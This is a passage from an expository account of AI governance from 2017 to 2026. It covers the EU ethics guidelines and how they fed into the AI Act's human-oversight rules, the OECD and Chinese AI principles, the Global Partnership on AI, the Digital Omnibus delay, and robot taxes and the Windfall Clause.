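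The group published a draft in December 2018 and received more than 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The final version appeared on 8 April 2019. It started from four principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and being able to explain a system) and turned them into seven requirements:

| Requirement | Examples of what the group wanted |
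|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People can make informed decisions about a system and step in when necessary |
| Technical robustness and safety | The system resists attacks and has a fallback plan |
| Privacy and data governance | Developers check the quality of their data and control who can see it |
| Transparency | Developers keep records of decisions, and people know when they are dealing with AI |
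| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Developers look for bias, and disabled people can use the system |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Developers consider energy use and effects on democracy |
| Accountability | Auditors can examine the system, and people it harms can seek redress |

The guidelines ended with a list of questions for developers, such as whether they had provided a "stop button" or another way to abort an operation safely. More than 350 stakeholders took part in a trial, according to Universidade Católica Portuguesa's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment*, and the group published a revised list in July 2020. The questions may help a team notice a problem before launch, but no authority checks the answers. Unlike Canada's questionnaire for government departments, the list imposes no extra safeguards on a risky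 system.

### How the group removed its red lines

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, was one of the four ethicists. He told Klöver and Fanta that the group had asked him and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to define "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow. After several workshops, their list included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automatic identification of people by facial recognition, and AI systems that conceal that they are AI.

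Industry members then pressed the group to delete the term "red lines" from the whole document. Pachl said the head of Digitaleurope, a lobby group whose members include Google, Facebook and Apple, had made sure the term was removed. The head of the lobby group declined to comment. The final version described these uses as "critical concerns" and told developers to weigh conflicting principles and document their choices.

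The group also cut a section on long-term risks, such as AI systems becoming intelligent enough to escape human control. In this case the strongest opposition came from two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, who threatened to withdraw if the section stayed. Google had just appointed Floridi, a philosopher, to its short-lived advisory council. The group replaced the section with a footnote recording that some members took such risks seriously and many others thought them unrealistic.

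Metzinger accused companies, and sometimes politicians, of ethics washing, in this case by prolonging a debate about ethics to postpone laws. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), the mathematician Olle Häggström, who had helped him draft passages that the group did not use, shared his disappointment. In slides for a European Parliament event that March, Metzinger (2019) complained that the non-negotiable red lines were gone. But he also noted that in some situations no trade-off would be ethically acceptable, and the final guidelines kept this point. The group therefore still accepted that limits existed but no longer specified them.

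Even Metzinger, who was "not proud" of the compromise, called the guidelines "the best in the world on the subject" in an article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. Klöver and Fanta praised their detail, including the advice to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before building it. In *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated the group, presented them as part of a longer effort to govern AI, which the subtitle calls "a continuous journey".

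The group's next document supports Smuha. In June 2019 the same 52 experts advised the EU and its member states on policy, and recommended a ban on scoring individuals on a mass scale. This was one of the red lines that industry members had resisted in the earlier text for developers, but within three months the group included it in its advice to legislators.

### Human oversight: from guideline to Article 14

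The guidelines allowed human oversight to take three forms. *Human Agency and Oversight*, an online guide to the requirement, explains that a human "in the loop" can intervene in every decision. A human "on the loop" helps design the system and monitors it while it runs. A human "in command" oversees the system's wider effects and decides whether and when to use it. The group thought that intervening in every decision was often neither possible nor desirable. It let developers choose the form of oversight, but wanted stricter testing wherever people had less of it.

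In February 2020 the Commission published a white paper on regulating AI. It found that existing laws already covered several of the seven requirements, but that in many industries they did not specifically cover transparency, traceability or human oversight. It proposed making human oversight compulsory for high-risk uses and gave examples. Only a person might be allowed to refuse someone social security benefits. Software might refuse a credit card application if a person could review the decision afterwards. A driverless car might need a stop button.

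Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, another ethicist from the group, complained in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts. However, the Commission had adopted the experts' requirement for human oversight and made it more specific.

The AI Act made the requirement a legal duty. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can "effectively" oversee it. The overseers must be able to understand its limits, notice faults, interpret its output, override it and bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Under another article, the organisation using the system must assign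 oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

Particular companies are now responsible for oversight and can be fined for neglecting it. But the duty covers far fewer systems than the guidelines did, and in one respect it is weaker than the white paper. Article 14 requires only that a person can overrule software that refuses benefits, not that a person makes each decision, although EU data protection law separately restricts fully automated decisions of this kind. Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, requiring two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. But governments can waive this rule for policing and border control, where a false match can do the most harm,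 if they consider it disproportionate.

The word "effectively" is also hard to apply. Suppose a benefits office uses software that recommends 1,000 refusals, of which 50 are wrong. An official who has two minutes for each file corrects ten of the errors, so 40 people are wrongly refused benefits even though someone reviewed every case. The provider can reply that it warned the office about automation bias and that the office set the pace of work. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address causes of this bias such as a system's design and the context in which people use it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) adds that it remains difficult to define effective oversight or test whether a company has achieved it. This vagueness matters more in a law than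 in a voluntary code, because a company that may be fined needs to know what is required.

### The OECD Recommendation

The OECD also began with a panel of more than 50 experts, who met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. Its ministers adopted the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) on 22 May. All 36 member countries and six others supported it from the start.

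Half of the Recommendation consists of principles for everyone who builds or runs AI systems:

- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being;
- human-centred values and fairness;
- transparency and explainability;
- robustness, security and safety;
- accountability.

The other half advises governments to invest in AI research, make data and computing resources available, adapt their regulations and allow controlled experiments, prepare workers for change, and cooperate with each other. This advice is largely meant to help AI spread, and it made the Recommendation easier to accept for governments that disliked regulation, including the first Trump administration.

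Governments that adhere to an OECD recommendation make a political commitment that no court can enforce, but the other members expect them to "do their best" to carry it out. The text also gives governments and companies a lot of freedom. For example, safeguards should be "appropriate to the context". In June 2019 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, welcomed a set of AI principles drawn from the Recommendation. This extended its reach to China, Russia and Saudi Arabia, although welcoming the principles was an even weaker commitment than adhering to the Recommendation.

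The OECD revised its definition of an AI system in 2023 to make clear that it covered generative AI. In May 2024 it added passages on misinformation and misuse to its Recommendation, and asked for ways to override, repair or safely shut down systems that risk causing undue harm. The Recommendation then had 47 adherents, including the EU, according to the OECD (2024).

The OECD (2024) counted 1,020 policy initiatives on AI in 70 jurisdictions, and national AI strategies in 41 of the 46 countries that had adhered to the principles. Governments reported these policies themselves, and many would presumably have funded AI research without any advice from the OECD. Its definition of an AI system is better evidence of influence. The EU adopted the revised version for the AI Act, and the Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation, adopted it for its treaty on AI, so the OECD's wording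 helps determine which systems binding law covers.

### China's principles and the limits of agreement

A committee of experts under China's Ministry of Science and Technology published its own eight governance principles on 17 June 2019, less than two weeks before the G20 summit. They were harmony and friendliness, fairness and justice, inclusion and sharing, respect for privacy, safety and controllability, shared responsibility, open cooperation, and agile governance.

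Most of the Chinese committee's principles have a counterpart in the OECD's text. Both texts called for AI systems to be reliable, explainable and traceable, opposed discrimination, and supported sharing the benefits widely. The Chinese committee also called for continuing research into the risks of more advanced AI, a subject that the EU's experts had reduced to a footnote.

The OECD and the Chinese committee agreed in substance on principles that described good engineering. Hospitals in Shanghai and Paris both want diagnostic software that works reliably and keeps a record of what it did. They agreed much less on principles that would limit the state. The OECD's members tied their principles to democratic values, which the Chinese committee did not mention. The committee wanted international cooperation to respect each country's own principles and practices. Both texts supported privacy,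 but Chinese police were already using facial recognition to track Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority.

Later laws followed the same pattern. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to uphold "core socialist values", while the EU restricted how police may use facial recognition. European governments also protected some of their own powers by exempting military and national security uses from the AI Act.

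### The Global Partnership on AI

In December 2018 Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI, partly modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments. The United States at first stayed out because it feared the panel would lead to heavy regulation. In June 2020 the EU and 14 countries, including the United States, launched a modified version as the Global Partnership on AI. The OECD hosted the partnership's secretariat. The members, which did not include China, committed to the OECD's principles.

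The Partnership's experts worked on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation. They mostly ran separate projects and, unlike the climate panel, did not produce regular assessments of the science. Another group took on that task after the Bletchley summit of 2023, when governments asked Yoshua Bengio to lead an international report on AI safety. In July 2024 the Partnership merged with the OECD's work on AI. The merged body kept the Partnership's name and had 44 member countries. Many of the same governments had been discussing the same principles in two bodies, so the merger removed some duplication.

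### Did the guidelines delay the law?

Metzinger's charge of delay has some support. The expert group was supposed to advise on legislation as well as ethics, but Klöver and Fanta report that it stopped discussing laws in November 2018, for about five months, because it feared missing the deadline for the guidelines. They observed that this gave Digitaleurope's members more time before any binding rules. In July 2019 Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming president of the Commission, promised legislation within her first 100 days, but the Commission produced only the white paper in that time. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Negotiations took another three years, and the guidelines played little part in that delay.

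The guidelines did, however, supply much of the law's content. The preamble of the AI Act lists the seven requirements, and six of them have clear counterparts among the duties for high-risk systems. The exception is societal and environmental well-being, which the Act leaves mostly to voluntary codes. The stop button and the warning about relying too much on AI both appeared in the group's 2019 questions for developers before they appeared in Article 14. Most of the subjects that the group had softened or cut also returned:

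| Subject | Final guidelines, 2019 | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring citizens | A concern | Banned if it leads to unjustified treatment or penalties in an unrelated area of life |
| Facial recognition in public | A concern | Police may not use it live, with exceptions such as searches for missing people |
| AI that conceals what it is | A concern | Providers must ensure that people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious |
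| Autonomous weapons | A concern | Not covered |
| Long-term risks | A footnote | Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks |

The guidelines gave officials drafting the Act a list of requirements that companies had already helped to write and test, which made it harder for those companies to argue that the requirements could not be met. Campaigners and members of the European Parliament also influenced the Act by demanding bans, and the release of ChatGPT did more than the work of ethicists to bring the most capable models under it.

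The EU guidelines had a different outcome from Google's principles because the Commission, which had asked for the guidelines, could also propose laws. The criticism that principles delay legislation is stronger when the organisation writing them would have to obey that legislation.

### The AI Act in December 2026

The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* sets out the stages in which the Act applies. Bans on practices such as social scoring have applied since February 2025, and rules for general-purpose models since August 2025. In August 2026 authorities gained the power to enforce these rules, and new transparency duties took effect. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has also banned AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material.

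The duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight, were due to start on 2 August 2026 but do not apply yet. Six days before that date, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states' slowness in setting up the authorities that would supervise companies. The European Parliament's *AI Act* gives the final vote on the amendment as 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions.

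The reason is fair, because a company can hardly prove that people oversee its system "effectively" before anyone has settled what that means. But the people these systems assess will wait 16 months longer for protection, and some much longer. In general, if a provider lawfully sells one unit of a system before the deadline, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. A company that launches a hiring program in November 2027 could therefore sell it for years without complying with Article 14. This gives companies a reason to launch early and then avoid major improvements.

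The amendment also weakened a duty that supports human oversight. Companies previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. Now they only have to take measures to support that understanding, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Overseers of high-risk systems will still need proper training, but only once the postponed duties apply.

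## Robot taxes and the Windfall Clause: sharing the gains, 2017–2020

The OECD's members agreed in 2019 that governments should prepare workers for AI, and the signatories of the Asilomar principles supported "shared prosperity", but neither group settled who would pay. Two other proposals named a payer. In February 2017 Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates suggested taxing robots that replaced workers. In 2020 researchers at Oxford proposed the Windfall Clause, a contract in which an AI company would promise the public part of any extremely large future profits. By December 2026 no country had introduced Gates's tax, and no leading AI company had announced signing the clause.

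### Forecasts of lost jobs

Both proposals responded to forecasts that AI would destroy jobs. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford estimated that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. With a group of machine learning researchers, they judged whether computers could do the work of 70 occupations. They then used those judgements in a statistical model to estimate the probability of automation for 702 occupations, based on how much dexterity, creativity and social skill each one needed. They counted every job in an occupation that scored above 70 per cent as high-risk.

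In a 2016 OECD paper, the economists Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn put the figure at 9 per cent. They used a survey in which workers described their daily work, and found that people with the same job title often did different things. Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping clerks a 98 per cent chance of automation, but in the survey only 24 per cent of these clerks could do their jobs without working in a group or dealing with people face to face. The survey-based method therefore counts mainly the bookkeepers who work alone with figures as replaceable, rather than nearly all of them.

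The second method describes jobs better, but it can still understate the losses. If software does half the work of ten bookkeepers, their employer may keep only five, even though none of the jobs could be fully automated. But cheaper bookkeeping may also bring in enough customers to keep all ten, so neither figure was a forecast of unemployment.

### The White House report of December 2016

The Executive Office of the President's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016) gave both estimates without choosing between them. For comparison, White House economists noted that shrinking and closing businesses already destroyed about 6 per cent of American jobs every three months, while other businesses created slightly more. They worried more about who would lose work and how quickly. By Frey and Osborne's figures, 83 per cent of jobs paying less than $20 an hour would come under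 pressure from automation, compared with 4 per cent of those paying more than $40. Earlier research had also found that people who lost their jobs in events such as plant closures still earned at least 10 per cent less a decade later.

The economists made their own estimate for driving jobs, based on the tasks involved. They calculated that self-driving vehicles could replace or substantially change 2.2 to 3.1 million of the about 3.7 million driving jobs in the United States. They put at least 80 per cent of heavy lorry drivers in this group but no more than 40 per cent of school bus drivers, because someone would still have to supervise the children.

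The economists recommended that the government invest in AI, educate and train people for new kinds of work, and help those who lost their jobs, including through stronger unemployment insurance and a new wage insurance scheme, which would pay part of the difference when someone had to take a worse-paid job. They acknowledged that most of these measures would be important even without AI, much as the White House had argued in October about its safety policies. If AI displaced a "significant proportion" of Americans, they said, the government would need to consider stronger measures, such as creating jobs. But they did not say what proportion would be significant, and the administration left office a month later.

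### Gates's tax, Europe's refusal and South Korea's cut

In Quartz's interview, *The robot that takes your job should pay taxes, says Bill Gates*, Gates argued for taxing companies' use of robots, partly to slow automation temporarily and partly to fund other work. Morris (2017), in *Bill Gates Says Robots Should Be Taxed Like Workers*, quotes his example of a factory worker who does $50,000 worth of work and pays tax on that income. Gates thought governments would tax a robot doing the same work "at a similar level". The money could pay people to care for the elderly, teach smaller classes and help children with special needs, jobs in which he expected human empathy to remain important.

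Suppose a worker costs a company $50,000 a year, of which $13,000 goes to the government in taxes, and a robot can do the job for $30,000. The company's profit rises by $20,000 and, at the 2017 American corporate tax rate of 35 per cent, it pays $7,000 more in tax, so the government loses $6,000 a year on this job. But the people who build and maintain the robot also pay taxes, and so will the worker after finding another job. Whether automation lowers total tax revenue depends on the rest of the economy.

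In Europe, the idea came from Mady Delvaux's May 2016 draft report on robots. According to Social Europe's *Taxing The Robots?* (2017), she suggested that companies might have to report how much robots and AI contributed to their results, so that governments could use the figures for taxes and social security contributions. The European Parliament rejected a robot tax in February 2017. *EU Lawmakers Call for Law Regulating Rise of Robots, Including Self-Driving Cars* (Prodhan, 2017) reported that the International Federation of Robotics welcomed the decision and argued that robots create jobs, citing the German car industry, which had many robots and many workers. This is weak evidence, since a successful carmaker will buy robots and hire people at the same time, while its less automated rivals lay people off. Delvaux complained that her colleagues had "disregarded the concerns of our citizens".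 The text they adopted did ask the Commission to monitor job losses and their effect on social security, according to Parltrack.

That August, newspapers described South Korea's plan to reduce its tax subsidy for automation as the world's first robot tax. Korean companies that invested in automation equipment could subtract between 3 and 7 per cent of the cost from their corporate tax bill. Yoon (2017), in *Korea takes first step to introduce 'robot tax'*, explains that this relief was due to expire at the end of 2017. The government proposed to extend it for two years but reduce the rate by up to two percentage points, so a company that had received 70 million won towards a billion-won machine would still get at least 50 million.

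### Why economists recommend a small tax

Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, called Gates's argument "profoundly misguided". WARC reported that he thought a government should make the economy as large as possible and then redistribute the gains. A 1971 theorem by the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees supports him. Under its assumptions, a government should tax people and never the things companies use to make other things, because taxing those things makes the economy produce less from the same resources.

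The theorem assumes that a government can tax different kinds of work at different rates. Real income taxes depend on how much people earn, not on what work they do, so there may be a case for a robot tax. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017; later revised) analysed this case using a model with two groups of workers. In the model, robots replace workers who do routine jobs and make the others more productive.

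Suppose a machinist earns $20 an hour and an engineer $60, and the government wants to give extra money to anyone who earns only $40,000 a year. The machinist works 2,000 hours for that income, but the engineer can earn it in 667 hours. If the payment is generous, some engineers will work less to claim it. Now suppose a tax on robots moves the two wages to $22 and $58. The machinist earns $44,000 for the same hours, and an engineer would have to work 759 hours to match that. Fewer engineers will find it worthwhile to cut their hours, so the government can afford to give machinists more. The tax is worth having as long as this benefit exceeds the output lost by using fewer robots.

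In the revised model, the best tax on robots is 5.1 per cent in the decade from 2018, 2.2 per cent in the next, 0.6 per cent in the third and zero after that. Rebelo and colleagues assume that people choose an occupation when young and cannot change it later. The tax helps older routine workers who chose their occupations before robots became cheap. A permanent tax would also encourage young people to enter occupations that were disappearing. A government would therefore have to promise to end the tax, but it would be tempted to break that promise whenever it wanted to help current routine workers.

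Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, reached a similar answer from data on wages. Their method needs only an estimate of how much robots have changed wages at different income levels, not a detailed account of how robots and people divide the work. A draft from April 2022 put the best tax rate between 3.78 and 6.42 per cent. Dizikes (2022), in *Should we tax robots?*, reports a range of 1 to 3.7 per cent for the published version. Costinot and Werning also found that the best tax rate might fall as robots spread, because each additional robot would have less effect on wages.

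A 3.7 per cent tax on a $100,000 robot is $3,700. To replace the $13,000 a year that the factory worker in the earlier example paid, a tax would have to raise $130,000 over ten years. Werning concluded that people who want a steep robot tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off". The economists also had a different purpose from Gates. In Rebelo and colleagues' model, automation increases total tax revenue, so the government has no lost revenue to replace, and the tax is useful only because it changes wages.

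These results reflect a period when machines mostly replaced routine work. Costinot and Werning used evidence about American industrial robots between 1990 and 2007, and Rebelo and colleagues' tax falls to zero because young people can move into occupations that robots do not threaten. Language models now write, program and analyse documents. If AI does the non-routine work too, young people will have no safer occupation to choose, and this argument for ending the tax fails. A government could respond with a larger robot tax, but taxing the profits of the companies that own the AI might be better.

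### What counts as a robot?

A robot tax needs a definition of "robot." EUnited Robotics, a European industry association, complained in February 2017 that politicians used the word for a wide range of AI, according to Heney (2017) in *European Parliament's motion on robotics regulation may bolster bureaucracy*. Summers asked why Gates had singled out robots when airport check-in kiosks and word processors also replaced workers.

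Rebelo and colleagues define a robot as anything that replaces routine workers and helps other workers. This is clear enough for a model, but a tax inspector could not apply it, because the same spreadsheet program may replace a clerk in one office and help an accountant in another. A narrow list of taxable machines would lead companies to buy unlisted ones or move the work abroad. A broad definition would turn the robot tax into a tax on all equipment, including equipment that creates jobs. South Korea's approach was simpler, because the government had already defined the machines it subsidised.

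### The Windfall Clause

A robot tax applies to every company that automates, but in *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) planned for the rarer case in which one or a few companies capture an enormous share of the gains from advanced AI. The six researchers, who included Dafoe, worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI. They feared that if machines could do almost any job better than people, many would be unable to earn a living while the owners of a few companies grew immensely rich.

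A company that signed the clause would owe almost nothing unless its annual profits before tax reached about 1 per cent of the world's total output. O'Keefe and colleagues offered a set of rates as an illustration. They applied them to a company that makes $5 trillion in 2060, when they expected world output to be $268 trillion:

| Profits as a share of world output | Share given away | Profits in this bracket | Payment |
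|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| Total | | $5,000 billion | $488.12 billion |

The company would give away just under 10 per cent of its profits. As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profits within its bracket, so the company always keeps more by earning more. OpenAI's 2019 profit cap instead limited what each investor could receive.

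O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that had reached the 20 per cent bracket. In 2018 only Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, was in the 1 per cent bracket, and Apple's profits were about 0.06 per cent of world output. Apple has since crossed the first threshold. It made about $133 billion before tax in the year to September 2025, when world output was about $117 trillion. If it had signed the clause, it would have owed roughly $150 million.

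### Why a company might sign before it expects to win

Signing the clause costs a company least while a windfall still looks unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues imagined a company in 2019 with a 1 per cent chance of making the $5 trillion profit by 2060, after which it would owe $488 billion a year for ever. Discounting future payments by 10 per cent a year, they put the expected cost of the promise at about $650 million. For comparison, Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of cash in 2015, gave $414 million that year, in the same inflation-adjusted dollars.

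The company would start to benefit immediately. It might recruit more easily, since many AI researchers had shown, as at Google in 2018, that they cared how their employer behaved. Customers might think better of it. Governments might be less inclined to tax it heavily or seize its assets, and foreign governments would have a reason to want it to succeed. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a study in which companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38 per cent lower wages than those with a poor one. Such companies probably differ in other ways too, so a single pledge would probably save much less.

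The clause's expected cost rises with a company's chance of success. If a company had a 20 per cent chance of owing the same sum in nine years, the same method would put the expected cost at about $380 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore called the project "time-sensitive". By 2026 the leading AI companies were much more likely to make enormous profits than in 2020, so it had become much harder to persuade them to adopt the clause.

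### Could anyone enforce it?

The company would make its promise to a distributor, an organisation set up to receive and spend the money. The distributor could sue if the company failed to pay. American courts often enforce promises to charities even when the donor gets nothing in return. Years of small payments in the 1 per cent bracket would also make it hard for the company to claim that it had never meant to be bound.

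O'Keefe and colleagues considered several ways a company might evade the Windfall Clause. It might move its profits to a subsidiary, so the clause should cover the whole corporate group. It might pay the money to shareholders first, but the law would not let it distribute money it already owed. It might sell its AI to a company that had not signed, but the clause would apply to the sale price, which would count as profit.

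Jan Leike, then a safety researcher at DeepMind, argued in a 2020 critique, later posted online as *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, that a company making $11 trillion a year could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape the clause for that year alone. Under the illustrative brackets, the company would owe about $1.7 trillion on such a profit in the economy of 2060, so it would have no reason to spend more than that to avoid paying. But even a small fraction of this sum would pay for more lawyers than any charity could afford. O'Keefe and colleagues suggested making the company pay the distributor's legal fees and giving the distributor access to any AI that would help the company in court. They admitted that the rule of law might not survive such a concentration of wealth.

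A court that found for the distributor might also award damages instead of ordering the company to make the promised payment. Damages normally reflect what a promise is worth when someone breaks it. If a judge instead used the promise's expected value at signing, the company might pay about $650 million to escape a debt of $488 billion a year. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, an essay by a law student, recommends stating in the contract that the court should order the promised payment. It also suggests that the company promise a special class of shares, because courts are more willing to order someone to hand over a thing that the other party cannot buy elsewhere.

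### Shareholders, public control and the threshold

Shareholders might object that the directors had no right to give their money away. Most large American companies follow Delaware law, which lets directors make charitable gifts that are reasonable and serve the company's interests. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost when it was signed. They compare the promise to the share options that Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which were a sensible reward for running a small company and later brought him more than $5 billion. The comparison is reasonable, but no court has ruled on a gift of this size.

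Investors could also prefer companies that had not signed, which would put signatories at a disadvantage. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed paying the distributor in shares and giving new investors a prior claim on the profits. They were not sure this would work and wrote that the project might not be worth pursuing if the harm to signatories proved unavoidable.

Other critics would rather have elected governments tax the profits and decide how to spend them. O'Keefe and colleagues agreed that taxes have more democratic legitimacy, and did not want the clause to prevent such taxes. Their best reply is that a national tax mostly benefits the country that collects it. If an American company put people out of work in Nigeria, an American tax would do little for those workers, whereas a distributor could spend the money anywhere.

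That leaves the distributor with decisions that are normally political, such as whether to send everyone cash or pay for malaria prevention, which may do more good per dollar. O'Keefe and colleagues suggested electing some of the distributor's managers, giving international organisations a role and letting individuals sue, but did not settle on a design. They also acknowledged that the clause would leave the company in full control of its AI.

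*The Windfall Clause* accepted that no company might ever reach the threshold, and said that other policies would have to deal with the more likely futures. The clause would also raise much less if the same profits were spread across several companies. Suppose one company's profits equal 9 per cent of world output. Under the illustrative brackets, it would give away 1.6 per cent of world output. If ten companies each earned 0.9 per cent instead, together they would give away only 0.08 per cent. Just as many people may have lost their jobs in the second case, but they would receive a twentieth as much.

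### Jobs, pledges and public funds in 2026

AI had not caused mass unemployment by late 2026, but there were signs of trouble for people starting their careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford reported in August that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. In October the Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, though total employment there had not noticeably dropped. Statistics Canada found that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that there were other causes.

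The forecasters of the 2010s were partly wrong about who would be affected. The OECD economists estimated that 44 per cent of American workers who had not finished high school held highly automatable jobs, compared with 1 per cent of those whose highest qualification was a bachelor's degree. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US calculated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend implied. They attributed the gap to people employers never hired, and named AI only as a possible cause. Retraining routine workers for office jobs was a natural remedy in 2016, but it looks less safe if office jobs are the ones at risk.

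Proposals like Gates's have returned. In October 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders called for a robot tax on large companies to help workers harmed by AI. The same month, Anthropic published a list of policies for governments to consider, including a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process and produce. Tokens are easier to count than robots, but such a tax would apply equally whether a model replaces a lawyer or helps one serve more clients.

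The arrangements most similar to the Windfall Clause are gifts of shares. One example is the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI, though the foundation chooses how to use it. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Anthropic's seven co-founders had each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity. These pledges do not depend on a windfall, but they bind only the founders.

Anthropic's list also included national wealth funds that would own stakes in AI companies. O'Keefe and colleagues had considered a similar fund in 2020 and expected resistance, because buying large stakes would be expensive and boards can block unwelcome buyers. However, a fund that held shares across the industry would avoid the clause's problem with thresholds, because it would receive about as much from ten companies that each earned 0.9 per cent of world output as from one that earned 9 per cent.
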